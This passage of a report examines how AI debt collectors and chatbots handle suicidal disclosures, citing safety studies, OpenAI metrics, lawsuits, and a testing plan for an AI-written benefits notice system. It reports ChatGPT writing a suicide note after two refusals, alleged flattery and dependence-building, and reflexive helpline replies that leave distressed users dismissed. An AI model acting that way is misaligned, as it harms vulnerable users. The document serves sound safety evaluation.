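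The Chinese caller's script had no such response, as none of its seven types of reply covers a disclosure. Choi and colleagues report no disclosure, but the script implies that if a borrower said she couldn't pay and didn't want to live, the software might classify this as "unable to pay", suggest that she borrow from her family and warn her about her credit record. If it couldn't classify her words, it would move to its closing lines, which refer her to customer service and may repeat the warning. A long silence, which occurred in 22% of calls, led to similar lines.

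Indirect remarks are even harder to handle. In one translated transcript, a man says twice that he is "looking for a way out". He probably meant a way to find the money, but a trained person could have asked. The caller suggested that he ask someone for a loan by five o'clock, and hung up.

A modern language model would be much more likely to recognise an explicit disclosure, but it might treat the disclosure as a bargaining tactic if it closely followed instructions like those Yang and colleagues give their collector. They tell the collector that the debtor may exaggerate and that it should not go along completely with the debtor's emotions. They also give it nine strategies, from "emotional appeasement" to "legal deterrent", and none involves stopping the negotiation or bringing in a person.

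None of these studies tested how AI debt collectors, including those now on the market, respond to a disclosure. Tests of how general chatbots respond to people in a crisis are only a partial guide, because an AI collector starts the conversation and is calling to collect a debt.

Handing the call to a person should be technically easy. The Chinese lender already had a system that dialled borrowers automatically and passed each answered call to an available human collector. A lender could use a similar system to connect someone in distress to staff trained in BLAKE, who could then make a warm referral to a crisis service. Some of these hand-overs would be false alarms, but each would take only a few minutes of staff time. The lender can call only when trained staff are on duty.

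## Chatbots that advise people at risk

People choose to consult a general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, whereas an AI debt collector calls people who did not ask to be contacted. A user can explain her circumstances or feelings before she gets any advice, so a chatbot may be able to help her in ways that a letter can't. This also makes the advice harder to check, because the same answer can be safe for one user and dangerous for another.

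Many people want this kind of help. Three in ten American adults use digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health, according to a survey cited in MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Among teenagers and young adults, another study put the share as high as one in five. (In the US, people can call or text 988 at any hour. In the UK and Ireland, Samaritans answer calls on 116 123.)

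### One budget for two people

Suppose two people each take home £1,600 a month, owe £1,800 on a credit card and ask a chatbot how to clear the debt quickly. It tells both of them to pay £300 a month for six months and to cut out everything that isn't essential. (This example ignores interest.)

One of them lives with his parents and spends £820 a month on his share of the bills, food and travel. He has £780 left, so he can easily afford the payments. The other spends £1,370 on rent, food, heating and travel, and is already £600 behind on her rent. She has £230 left, so paying £300 to the card company leaves her £70 short every month. If she takes that from the rent, after six months she will owe her landlord

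£600 + 6 × £70 = £1,020

She will have paid off the card but may lose her home. A debt adviser would normally tell her to deal with the rent first and ask the card company to accept less.

Cutting out extras could also hurt her. Suppose she has been having suicidal thoughts, and a weekly bus trip to see her sister is one of the few things that helps. The bus fare looks like an extra in a budget, but support like her sister's matters in O'Connor and Kirtley's model.

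Nothing in the chatbot's answer is false, and a reviewer who saw only the question and answer would probably approve it. The chatbot could have avoided most of the danger by asking whether the user was behind on anything else.

### Rating the same answers twice

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much this kind of knowledge changes a safety rating. They prepared 48 questions about health and money, inspired by Reddit posts, that anyone might ask whatever their circumstances. They put these to three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

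The researchers also recruited people with postgraduate degrees who said they had worked in healthcare or financial advice. These participants invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made each other worse, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness.

Another language model, OpenAI's o3, rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The ratings reflected the likelihood and severity of harm and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. The model rated the answers once for a generic user and again when given a client's profile.

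| Client's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 (safe) | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | About the same for money, 4 for health |
| High | 5 | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

The drop for highly vulnerable clients appeared in all three models, for both health and financial advice. An average over all users could easily hide it. If 80% of users had low vulnerability, 15% medium and 5% high, with ratings of 5.5, 4.5 and 3, the average would be about 5.2, which still counts as safe.

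The main weakness of the study is that nobody compared o3's ratings with those of human experts, as Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge. The model might mark an answer down because the profile lists many problems, even if none of them makes the advice riskier. Adding irrelevant problems to some profiles would have tested this. The direction of the result is believable because advice like the budget above is worse for some people, but the two-point drop may be due as much to how o3 grades as to the answers themselves.

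### Whether users can close the gap by saying more

People who ask for advice often mention something about themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from a client's profile to each question and collected new answers. To choose the facts, they asked 100 regular users of language models per theme what they would be most likely to mention, and ten professionals per theme what mattered most for safe advice.

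With the added facts, the rating of answers for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4. That was still about a point lower than the rating from a grader who knew nothing about the client.

Users mostly chose the same facts as professionals. On average, 4.5 of users' top five facts for health questions were also in the professionals' top five, as were 3.75 of their top five for money questions. However, what people say they would disclose may differ from what they type when they are frightened or ashamed.

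The remaining gap may be due to missing information, since even the fullest questions left out nine of the fourteen facts in each profile. The models may also have had enough information and failed to use it. If facts were missing, a chatbot should ask more questions before it answers, but this would achieve little if the models did not use the facts they had. Giving the models the whole profile would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

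*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that language models avoid help that is unsafe for a particular user. In its tests, the models' average safety scores were 16.7% for risks to mental health and 10.3% for risks to physical health, though two Claude models did much better. Telling the models always to follow instructions made them less safe. The results date from early 2025, and several generations of models have been released since.

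Knowing more about a user can also make a chatbot less careful. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) introduces a test for chatbots that remember earlier conversations, and describes how personal details can make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, after months of cheerful messages about getting fit for a wedding, a chatbot might treat a request for a dangerously strict diet as part of the same plan, when it might have been more cautious with a stranger. A chatbot's memory therefore has to include signs of risk as well as hobbies and plans.

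### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

In autumn 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. MPR News multiplied this by the 900 million users that OpenAI reports and got 1.35 million people a week.

This figure leaves out people who only hint at what they are thinking. It is also very sensitive to error because it is so small. OpenAI can't have staff read every conversation, so the count must come largely from software. If that software wrongly flagged five users in every 10,000, those mistakes would make up a third of the total.

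Nor is it possible to compare a weekly figure with surveys that ask about the past year. If the same people showed these signs every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If they were different people each week, it would be

52 × 0.15% = 7.8%

The real number is somewhere in between. Either way, users of a large chatbot routinely disclose suicidal thoughts, and its developer has to plan for that. The number doesn't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, since many of these users may have turned to it because they were already in trouble.

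### How OpenAI scores its replies

OpenAI changed ChatGPT at about the time it released that estimate. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes expanded access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks and a system that moves sensitive conversations to safer models. In OpenAI's tests, the share of replies about suicide that met the company's standard rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

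OpenAI also asked outside experts to review more than 1,800 replies, which is the closest its published figures come to a comparison with clinicians' judgement. On self-harm and suicide, the newer GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in a sample of 630, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how often GPT-5 still failed. It could mean a fall from 40 undesired answers in 100 to about 19, or from ten to about five.

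For its regular safety tests, OpenAI uses language models as graders, which make mistakes of their own. The main measure at that time was called "not_unsafe", the share of replies that contained nothing its policies forbid. OpenAI published these results for GPT-5.2 in December 2025:

| Test | Instant (5.1) | Instant (5.2) | Thinking (5.1) | Thinking (5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 92.5% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 96.3% |
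| Mental health | 88.3% | 99.5% | 68.4% | 91.5% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 94.5% | 93.8% | 78.5% | 95.5% |

The "Thinking" models work through a problem at length before they reply. GPT-5.1 Thinking did much worse on mental health than the faster version of GPT-5.1, so more reasoning doesn't necessarily make a chatbot safer for people in distress.

By September 2026, the tests had become harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is clear only from the conversation as a whole. These are closer to the way many people disclose their intent, and GPT-6 Astra did significantly better on them than earlier models. It also did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on self-harm tests for users under 18. OpenAI ran its main safety tests without the extra safeguards used in ChatGPT, so the product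 may perform better than the model did alone.

OpenAI builds its tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, so the scores don't describe ordinary use. A 9% failure rate on those tests therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails about 120,000 of 1.35 million people a week. But even a 1% failure rate among those users would mean 13,500 bad conversations every week.

A bigger problem with these scores is that a reply can pass by containing nothing forbidden and still be useless to the person reading it. It might give a long list of sensible suggestions to someone who can barely get out of bed, or fail to ask whether she is safe tonight. A clinician would want to know what the chatbot should have asked, which a test for forbidden content can't show.

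### Whether replies get worse in long conversations

When a person talks to a chatbot for months, the conversation in which she asks for something dangerous may not include a warning sign from an earlier one. In late 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. In May 2026 it reported further improvement in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, with a 50% gain in safe responses about suicide and self-harm within long conversations and a 39% gain across separate ones.

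These figures are hard to reconcile. A score already above 95% can't rise by half, so OpenAI must have used a harder test in May, or the 50% must measure something else, such as the fall in unsafe responses. The percentages also don't show where the model started. A 50% gain could take it from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and the difference would matter greatly to someone in a crisis.

Part of the change comes from what OpenAI calls safety summaries. When a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a separate model writes a short factual note, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time if a later conversation raises the same concern. In more than 4,000 checks, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a note could lead ChatGPT to treat an innocent question as a sign of risk, or to overlook real danger.

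This evidence suggests that long conversations have been a weak point and that newer models handle them better, but it doesn't measure how much a chatbot's replies deteriorate as a conversation goes on. To measure that, a tester could put the same disclosure in the second message of one conversation and the two-hundredth of another, then ask clinicians who don't know which is which to rate the replies.

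### One conversation that a psychologist read

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked in health policy, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her family found that she had been confiding in ChatGPT. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave the nearly 1,800-page chat log to the broadcaster NPR, and MPR News published NPR's account.

Rottenberg had been struggling with anxiety, poor sleep, depression and physical health problems while she looked for work. She had a therapist and was living with supportive parents, but none of them knew she was suicidal. Most of her chats with ChatGPT were about everyday things such as recipes and job applications, but she had also used a popular set of instructions from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry.

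When Reiley's daughter told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her six steps, which included seeing a professional, making a safety plan and calling 988. Nobody knows whether she called. Reiley thought her daughter had found the advice easy to ignore because it had so many bullet points. Readers of debt letters can miss offers of help in much the same way.

NPR asked Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a charity for people with suicidal thoughts, to read the log. She concluded that the chatbot was answering Rottenberg's requests without responding to her state of mind. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking when they had started that day and what had happened just before. She also noticed Rottenberg's shame, which the chatbot never raised, and thought the chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell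 her therapist.

The chatbot also wrote a suicide note for Rottenberg the third time she asked, after refusing twice.

The log is unusually good evidence of what the chatbot wrote. But Whiteside read it knowing how it ended, which makes missed chances easier to see. The log also can't show how Rottenberg would have acted without the chatbot. Reiley believes her daughter would probably have confided in other people and might still be alive. That is plausible, but Rottenberg might also have told no one. The chatbot's replies were clearly inadequate, and OpenAI had to improve them whether or not they contributed to her death.

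OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since strengthened ChatGPT's replies with help from mental health experts. Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Other families have sued. In June 2026, a Canadian mother filed a case against OpenAI in the United States, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

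*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the group and its partners had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California. The courts there have combined many of these into one coordinated proceeding.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and the attorneys general of eight other states, including Arizona and West Virginia, followed on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. The harms they list include assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging delusions. They also allege that OpenAI designed its chatbots to flatter users and make them dependent.

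The same lawyers represent the states in eight new lawsuits, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. This suggests that the lawsuits did not come from eight separate investigations. The central charge concerns what OpenAI told the public, so it may be easier to prove than a claim that a chatbot contributed to a particular death.

In a private lawsuit against OpenAI, the parents of a woman with epilepsy who later died allege that ChatGPT planned how she should reduce the medicine that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If they are right, ChatGPT gave advice that nobody could judge without knowing the patient.

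All of these are allegations, and OpenAI disputes at least some of them. In an earlier case over the death of an American teenager, it denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had encouraged him to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. That may be true, but a court would have to look at the whole conversation. ChatGPT encouraged Rottenberg to seek help too, and in the same log it eventually wrote something it had twice refused to write.

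### From a phone number to a person

Giving someone a helpline number is only signposting. Trusted Contact, an optional feature OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2026, is closer to a warm referral. The user names someone, who has to agree to the role. If the user later talks about suicide or self-harm, ChatGPT tells them that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person themselves. A small trained team reviews what happened. If the team sees a serious concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message that asks them to check in with the user but gives no details of the chat.

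Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI's chosen-contact feature was a small step in the right direction. She would prefer a trained person to join the conversation when someone is in danger. People can avoid the feature by using another account, and someone whose chosen contact declines could become more distressed. OpenAI reported good adoption but gave no numbers.

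If each of 1.35 million users a week needed twenty minutes, that would take 450,000 hours a week, or about 13,000 full-time staff on a 35-hour week. OpenAI could start with the most serious cases and pay existing crisis services to do some of the work.

Privacy is a harder problem. Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she had told no one else, and part of a chatbot's appeal may be that it won't tell anyone. OpenAI explains in *Helping people when they need it most* that it doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. People who fear that a chatbot will alert their family or the police may well stop telling it how they feel. An optional contact whom the user chooses is a reasonable compromise, though it will miss people who have nobody to name.

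### When caution feels like dismissal

A developer worried about lawsuits could make its chatbot end every difficult conversation with a helpline number. Missing a disclosure of suicidal planning is far worse than giving someone a number she doesn't need, so some excess caution is justified. But because explicit signs of such planning are rare, even accurate detection software would raise mostly false alarms.

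Take a million users in a week, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, show such signs. Suppose the software catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everybody else:

correct alerts: 0.95 × 1,500 = 1,425

false alarms: 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985

Only one alert in eight would be correct. Many of the people wrongly flagged would not be bothered. Some, upset about a bereavement or a debt but not suicidal, would be given a phone number while trying to explain what had happened.

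A helpline number can also fail to help people who are suicidal, as it did for the young person in Yi and colleagues' interviews who kept getting automatic replies. This is weak evidence, but it fits Whiteside's view that many suicidal people already feel isolated and ashamed. Someone who finally says what she is thinking and gets the same reply three times may conclude that there is no point in telling anyone else.

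OpenAI now tests for excessive caution as well as for unsafe replies. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental warnings, and it also handles harmful requests more safely. So developers can sometimes reduce both problems at once. When OpenAI checked whether safety summaries made everyday chats worse, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. However, that comparison covered ordinary conversations, and people in distress are the most likely to feel dismissed.

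Suppose the carer from the first example in this report types, "I can't face this letter any more." If a chatbot refuses to discuss the letter and gives her a helpline number, she still has the debt and has one fewer place to ask about it. The chatbot could ask her directly whether she is thinking about suicide. If she says yes, it should deal with that first and help her reach a person. If she says no, it can give her the number in case that changes, and help her write to the benefits office to dispute the hours and ask it to pause collection.

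## Testing a notice system before and after release

A hypothetical benefits agency is about to send 100,000 overpayment notices that ask for £400 each on average. Software has compared pay records with benefit records to work out who owes money, a language model has written every letter, and a chatbot will answer the replies. Testing the system in six steps, four of them before anyone gets a letter, would be safer than sending every notice at once and waiting for complaints.

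### Step 1: Check that the debts are real

The agency picks 400 cases at random, and experienced officers work out each debt again using pay records from the employer. If they used the same data as the software, they would probably repeat its mistakes. Suppose they find that 12 of the 400 people owe nothing. That is 3%, which suggests about 3,000 false demands in the whole batch. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be from 1,700 to 5,200.

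The officers then look for what the 12 people have in common. If 20 people in the sample had two jobs and 10 of them owed nothing, about half of all demands to people with two jobs may be false, even though the overall error rate looks low. The agency should hold back notices to people with two jobs until it has fixed the rule.

Without such checks, HMRC recently stopped families' child benefit because data wrongly suggested that they had emigrated. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* reports that 23,000 families wrongly lost the benefit. According to the article, the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that HMRC had removed checks against payroll records because it lacked experienced staff. A payroll check could have caught many of these errors, since a parent who still works for a British employer has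 probably not emigrated. The auditors still thought HMRC was right to look for new methods, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026).

A letter can also be wrong even when the record is right, because the model may change a figure or invent a rule. Software can compare the amount, dates and phone number in all 100,000 letters with the records. It is less likely to catch a false sentence such as "you must pay before you can appeal", so staff need to read a sample too.

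### Step 2: Check that readers understand the letter

The agency gives letters to 100 people, including some who find reading difficult and some who have been in debt. After putting the letter away, each person explains in their own words how much they are being asked to pay, by when, and how to dispute it. If 90 people get each answer right, as few as 70 may get all three right, because the 10 who get each answer wrong may be different people. At that rate, up to 30,000 people in the full batch of 100,000 could misunderstand something important.

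Testers should also ask what readers think will happen if they can't pay. Bond and Holkar describe people in financial difficulty who fear losing their home, their children or even their freedom. A letter that never mentions prison can still leave someone expecting it, and checking the letter for false statements wouldn't reveal this.

These tests make letters look clearer than they are, because a paid volunteer reads more calmly than someone who has just learned she owes £400. The agency could show some volunteers only the first few lines, since many recipients will read no further. It also needs to test more than one letter, because the model writes each one differently. The longest letters, translated letters and letters covering several periods of overpayment are the most likely to confuse people.

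### Step 3: Run test conversations

(In the UK and Ireland, Samaritans answer calls on 116 123 at any hour. In the US, people can call or text 988.)

Next, the agency tests the chatbot with simulated recipients. Each is a language model instructed to play, for example, a carer who thinks the agency has her hours wrong. The agency can run thousands of these conversations overnight to check whether the chatbot corrects a mistake, pauses collection during a dispute and brings in a staff member when someone discloses suicidal thoughts.

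Some disclosures should be indirect and spread over the conversation. A woman might ask about the deadline, mention that she isn't sleeping, ask about instalments and then remark that her family would manage better without her. Peart, Hafner and Rocher tested the effect of this spacing in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026). They worked with three mental health support workers on nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each scenario had five warning signs, which the user either gave together in one message or spread across a 21-message conversation about everyday tasks. The support workers decided what a good reply would do, from suggesting support to setting the task aside.

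Four of the six models met that standard in 26–59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3–6% when they were spread out. The other two, both Claude models, did much better, with 68–97% and 59–87%. The users' messages were scripted, so differences in what they wrote can't explain the gap. The exact percentages depend on one everyday conversation and three people's standards, but a chatbot that passes a test with one explicit message could still miss most gradual disclosures.

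A chatbot can detect a disclosure of suicidal thoughts and still reply unsafely. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and found that riskier replies came mainly from overlooking the disclosure, but also from refusing to engage with it. Telling the models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer. The agency therefore has to rerun its tests after adding a line to the chatbot's instructions, rather than assume that the line solved the problem.

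Ready-made tests can help, such as the 10,003 messages collected in *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Many express distress indirectly, and they are written as forum posts, searches, openings to a counselling chat or answers to an intake form. Most of the messages come from Singapore and some use local slang, so a British agency would need to add phrases that its own staff and local helplines hear.

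Even experts interpret such messages differently. When three peer supporters and three clinicians labelled the same 30 cases, two people from the same profession shared only about half of the labels that either had used. Experts who helped design the labels stressed the importance of asking a follow-up question when a single message is unclear. The agency can test for this by failing any reply that goes straight back to the debt.

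### How closely simulated recipients match real people

Simulated users tend to be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users who brought the same airline and shopping problems to a customer service system. The system succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who gave more information at the start and complained less. One widely used model was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

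The errors can also go the other way. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users made a shopping assistant look worse than it was on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Swapping the model that played the customer changed the assistant's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The average gap between simulated and real results was about 12 points for American speakers of standard English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A notice system could therefore pass a simulated test and still fail some groups of recipients badly.

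Simulated patients with depression can also move on from their problems too quickly. In *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026), they began to do so by about their third message. In the comparison conversations, which people had acted out or written for pay, over 40% of patients were still stuck after 16 messages. Testing a chatbot on the simulated patients would reveal little about how it responds to someone who keeps returning to the same fear.

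*The Average Patient* (2026) compares answers from 17 models with those of real people who had the same total questionnaire score. The models' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On a depression questionnaire, simulated patients with high scores reported all of the first eight symptoms at least 99% of the time, while only about half of comparable real people did. The simulated patients would therefore hardly ever include someone who sleeps and eats well but feels like a burden. Giving the model a real person's pattern of symptoms to put into words restored half to two-thirds of the missing variety in interviews. The agency should therefore use detailed profiles instead of labels such as "moderately depressed".

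Simulated recipients are therefore useful for finding failures, but they give poor estimates of how often failures will happen. If the chatbot mishandles a polite, talkative simulated carer, it will probably mishandle real ones too, but handling the simulated carer well is much weaker evidence that it will handle real ones well. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulated users and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The agency could pay people who have been in debt, but are not currently in crisis, to play recipients, and have support on hand for them.

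### Step 4: Have people rate the messages

Clinicians and people with experience of debt or suicidality then rate the letters and the chatbot's replies. Some raters see only the message, while others also see the recipient's circumstances. Kempermann and colleagues found that this information made a big difference to automated ratings. A benefits agency can act on this more easily than a chatbot company because it may already know that someone is disabled, a carer or recently bereaved. If raters judge a letter safe on its own but dangerous for a new widow, the agency should change what it sends her.

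People can't read every test conversation, so the agency will want software to grade most of them. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked automated grading against six clinicians, with three clinicians rating each of 90 simulated conversations. The clinicians agreed with each other at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The main automated grader agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81.

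The average is impressive, but missed dangers matter more here. The study's four graders caught only 77–85% of what most clinicians rated as potentially very harmful. The simulated users weren't fully reliable either. Clinicians' ratings of how openly these users disclosed information matched the researchers' instructions only 36.5% of the time, so a test meant to cover guarded people may include too few of them.

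*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, a 2026 evaluation of a tool to help people choose antidepressants, also found that its automated grader did less well on the hard cases. The grader's results on medical facts were close to human annotators' overall (0.93 out of 1) but worse where the researchers had altered the facts (0.77).

The agency should concentrate its clinicians' time on the disclosure conversations that the grader passed, because they will find more of the missed dangerous replies there. Suppose the agency runs 10,000 test conversations, 1,000 of which include a disclosure, and the chatbot gives a dangerous reply to 200 of those disclosures. A grader that catches 80% of these replies and raises no false alarms misses 40. If clinicians read 200 random conversations from everything the grader passed, they will find about one of the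 missed replies. If they read 200 random disclosure conversations that it passed, they will find about ten.

Agreement between experts can be much lower than Bentley and colleagues found. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies using shared instructions. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a similar scale, and was lowest for suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different priorities, such as avoiding immediate danger, keeping the person talking or respecting their culture.

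Bentley and colleagues trained their raters together and gave them a detailed checklist. All six raters also worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test. These conditions probably helped them agree, but raters can agree with each other while using a checklist that leaves out something important. The agency also shouldn't let an average hide a serious objection. If three raters give a message 5, 5 and 1 out of 5, the average of 3.7 looks acceptable, but the agency should ask the third rater what is wrong with the message.

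### Step 5: Release in stages and compare wordings

The agency now sends 500 letters, then 5,000, then 20,000, and then the rest. It waits until the payment deadline has passed before starting the next stage, because penalties and many calls come after the deadline. The government expanded Robodebt before dealing with its flaws.

At each stage the agency also randomly sends each person one of two versions of the notice. One might begin with the amount and deadline, and the other with how to challenge the decision.

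### Why suicide can't be the trial's main outcome

The agency would most like to know which wording leads to fewer suicides, but suicide is too rare for a trial of this size. This formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who have the outcome with the first wording, and p₂ is the share with the second. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power) and limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no difference.

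If 13% of people have suicidal thoughts with the first wording and the second cuts this by a quarter, to 9.75%, the trial needs

7.85 × (0.1131 + 0.0880) ÷ 0.0325² ≈ 1,500 people per group

| Outcome within a year | First wording | After a fall of a quarter | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 62 per 100,000 | 46.5 per 100,000 | About 355,000 |
| Suicide attempt | 3% | 2.25% | About 7,100 |
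| Suicidal thoughts | 13% | 9.75% | About 1,500 |

The suicide rate comes from Rojas's study of newly registered Swedish debtors, and the other two rates are for people in problem debt in the English survey that Bond and Holkar used. The agency's recipients may differ from both populations, but no plausible suicide rate would make the trial in the first row practical. With 50,000 people assigned to each wording, one wording would have to lead to about 60% fewer suicides than the other for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

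Even the smaller numbers are probably too low, because a change of wording is unlikely to cut suicidal thoughts by a quarter. Detecting a one-tenth reduction would take about 10,000 people per group. If only one in five answered the survey, as in the American study of medical debt, the agency would have to invite all 100,000 recipients.

### Depression and distress scores

A *proxy outcome* is a measurable stand-in for a harm too rare to measure directly. Scores on short questionnaires about depression, anxiety and distress are the obvious choice.

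| Scale | What it covers | Period | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression, including thoughts of self-harm or being better off dead | Past two weeks | 0 to 27, with 10 or more the usual threshold for depression |
| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety | Past two weeks | 0 to 21 |
| K6 | Six signs of general distress, such as hopelessness | Past 30 days | 0 to 24 |

A trial needs fewer people to detect a difference in average scores than a difference in how often a rare event happens. To detect a difference of d standard deviations, it needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people per group, so a small difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 per group. Timing also matters, because if the agency sends the K6 a week after the letter, most of the 30 days it asks about will be from before the letter arrived.

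The last question on the PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of self-harm, so an agency that includes it has a duty to respond to the answers. If someone reports such thoughts, a trained person should read the answer and respond the same day. An agency that can't arrange this should leave the question out, but then it won't measure the symptom that matters most here.

Proxies can also mislead. A woman who sleeps badly, eats badly and is always tired can get the same PHQ-9 score, 9, as a man who feels worthless, hopeless and better off dead. Comparing only average totals would hide this difference, so the agency should look at the answers on hopelessness and self-harm separately.

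Readers of a vague letter might be less distressed two weeks later because they don't realise they owe anything, but then a penalty arrives in the sixth week. The agency should measure distress again after the deadline and check what people have understood. The most distressed people may also be the least likely to answer the survey, so a wording that drives more of them away will seem less distressing than it is. Even a real fall in distress doesn't establish that fewer people will attempt suicide.

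### Whether it is fair to randomise

Recipients didn't ask for these letters and can't opt out of their debt to the agency, so experimenting on them needs a good justification. The best one is that the agency will send them a letter anyway. If it sends everyone the same version, it exposes them all to any mistake in that version and will struggle to tell afterwards whether the wording did harm. If it doesn't know which of two versions is better, comparing them puts nobody at a known disadvantage. Medical researchers call this uncertainty *equipoise*.

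This argument doesn't justify every comparison. The agency shouldn't threaten half of the recipients to find out whether threats work, and both wordings should first pass the earlier steps. It also shouldn't randomise who gets a phone number or a pause in collection during a dispute. The American charity could fairly choose at random whose medical debts to cancel because it couldn't afford to cancel them all, but an agency can print a phone number on every letter.

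Consent is harder to handle, because asking people's permission before sending them a demand would add another worrying message, and those who agreed would probably differ from those who didn't. A reasonable compromise is for an outside ethics committee to approve the trial, the agency to publish its plan, and recipients to decide whether to answer the survey. Some people will still object to experiments by an office that controls their income. Their objection is strong when the trial tests how to get more money from people, but weaker when it tests whether people understand a letter and how it makes them feel.

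### Why repayment alone is a bad measure

The agency already records who pays, so repayment is the easiest result to compare. Suppose 30,000 of the 50,000 people who get a stern letter pay within a month, compared with 27,000 of those who get a plainer one. If each person pays £400, the stern letter brings in £1.2 million more.

But if 3% of the debts are still false, 1,500 people in each group owe nothing. Suppose 900 of them pay after the stern letter, but only 300 pay after the plainer one because the others realise that they can dispute the debt. The stern letter has then taken an extra

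600 × £400 = £240,000

from people who owed nothing, and the repayment figures count this as success. Some of the people who did owe the money may have paid it out of their rent.

Better measures include successful disputes, refunds, and affordable payment plans that people still keep to after six months. The agency should also recheck the debts of a random sample of people who paid without complaint, because someone frightened into paying a false debt may never tell anyone.

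### Step 6: Watch for complaints, silence and distress

After the full release, the agency tracks how many people complain, how many complaints it upholds and how long callers wait. A low number of complaints is good news only if people can easily find out how to complain.

The agency should check why people haven't replied to a notice before it penalizes them. If 40,000 people don't reply, staff can pick 200 of them at random and try to reach them another way. If 60 of the 200 never saw the letter, about 12,000 of the 40,000 may be facing penalties for ignoring a letter they didn't see.

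A trained person should review every disclosure in the chat or on the phone, and the agency should keep surveying a random sample of recipients. Before release, it should decide what would make it stop the letters, such as the chatbot missing an explicit disclosure or a sudden rise in upheld disputes. The person who can stop the letters shouldn't depend on the team with the savings target. If the agency or its supplier changes the language model, the agency should retest the letters and chatbot, because the earlier results came from a different system.

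### Reviewing deaths

If the 100,000 recipients had the same suicide rate as the Swedish debtors, about 62 would die by suicide in a year, or roughly five a month. The agency can't dismiss these deaths just because it expected some, although it also can't assume that its letter caused each one.

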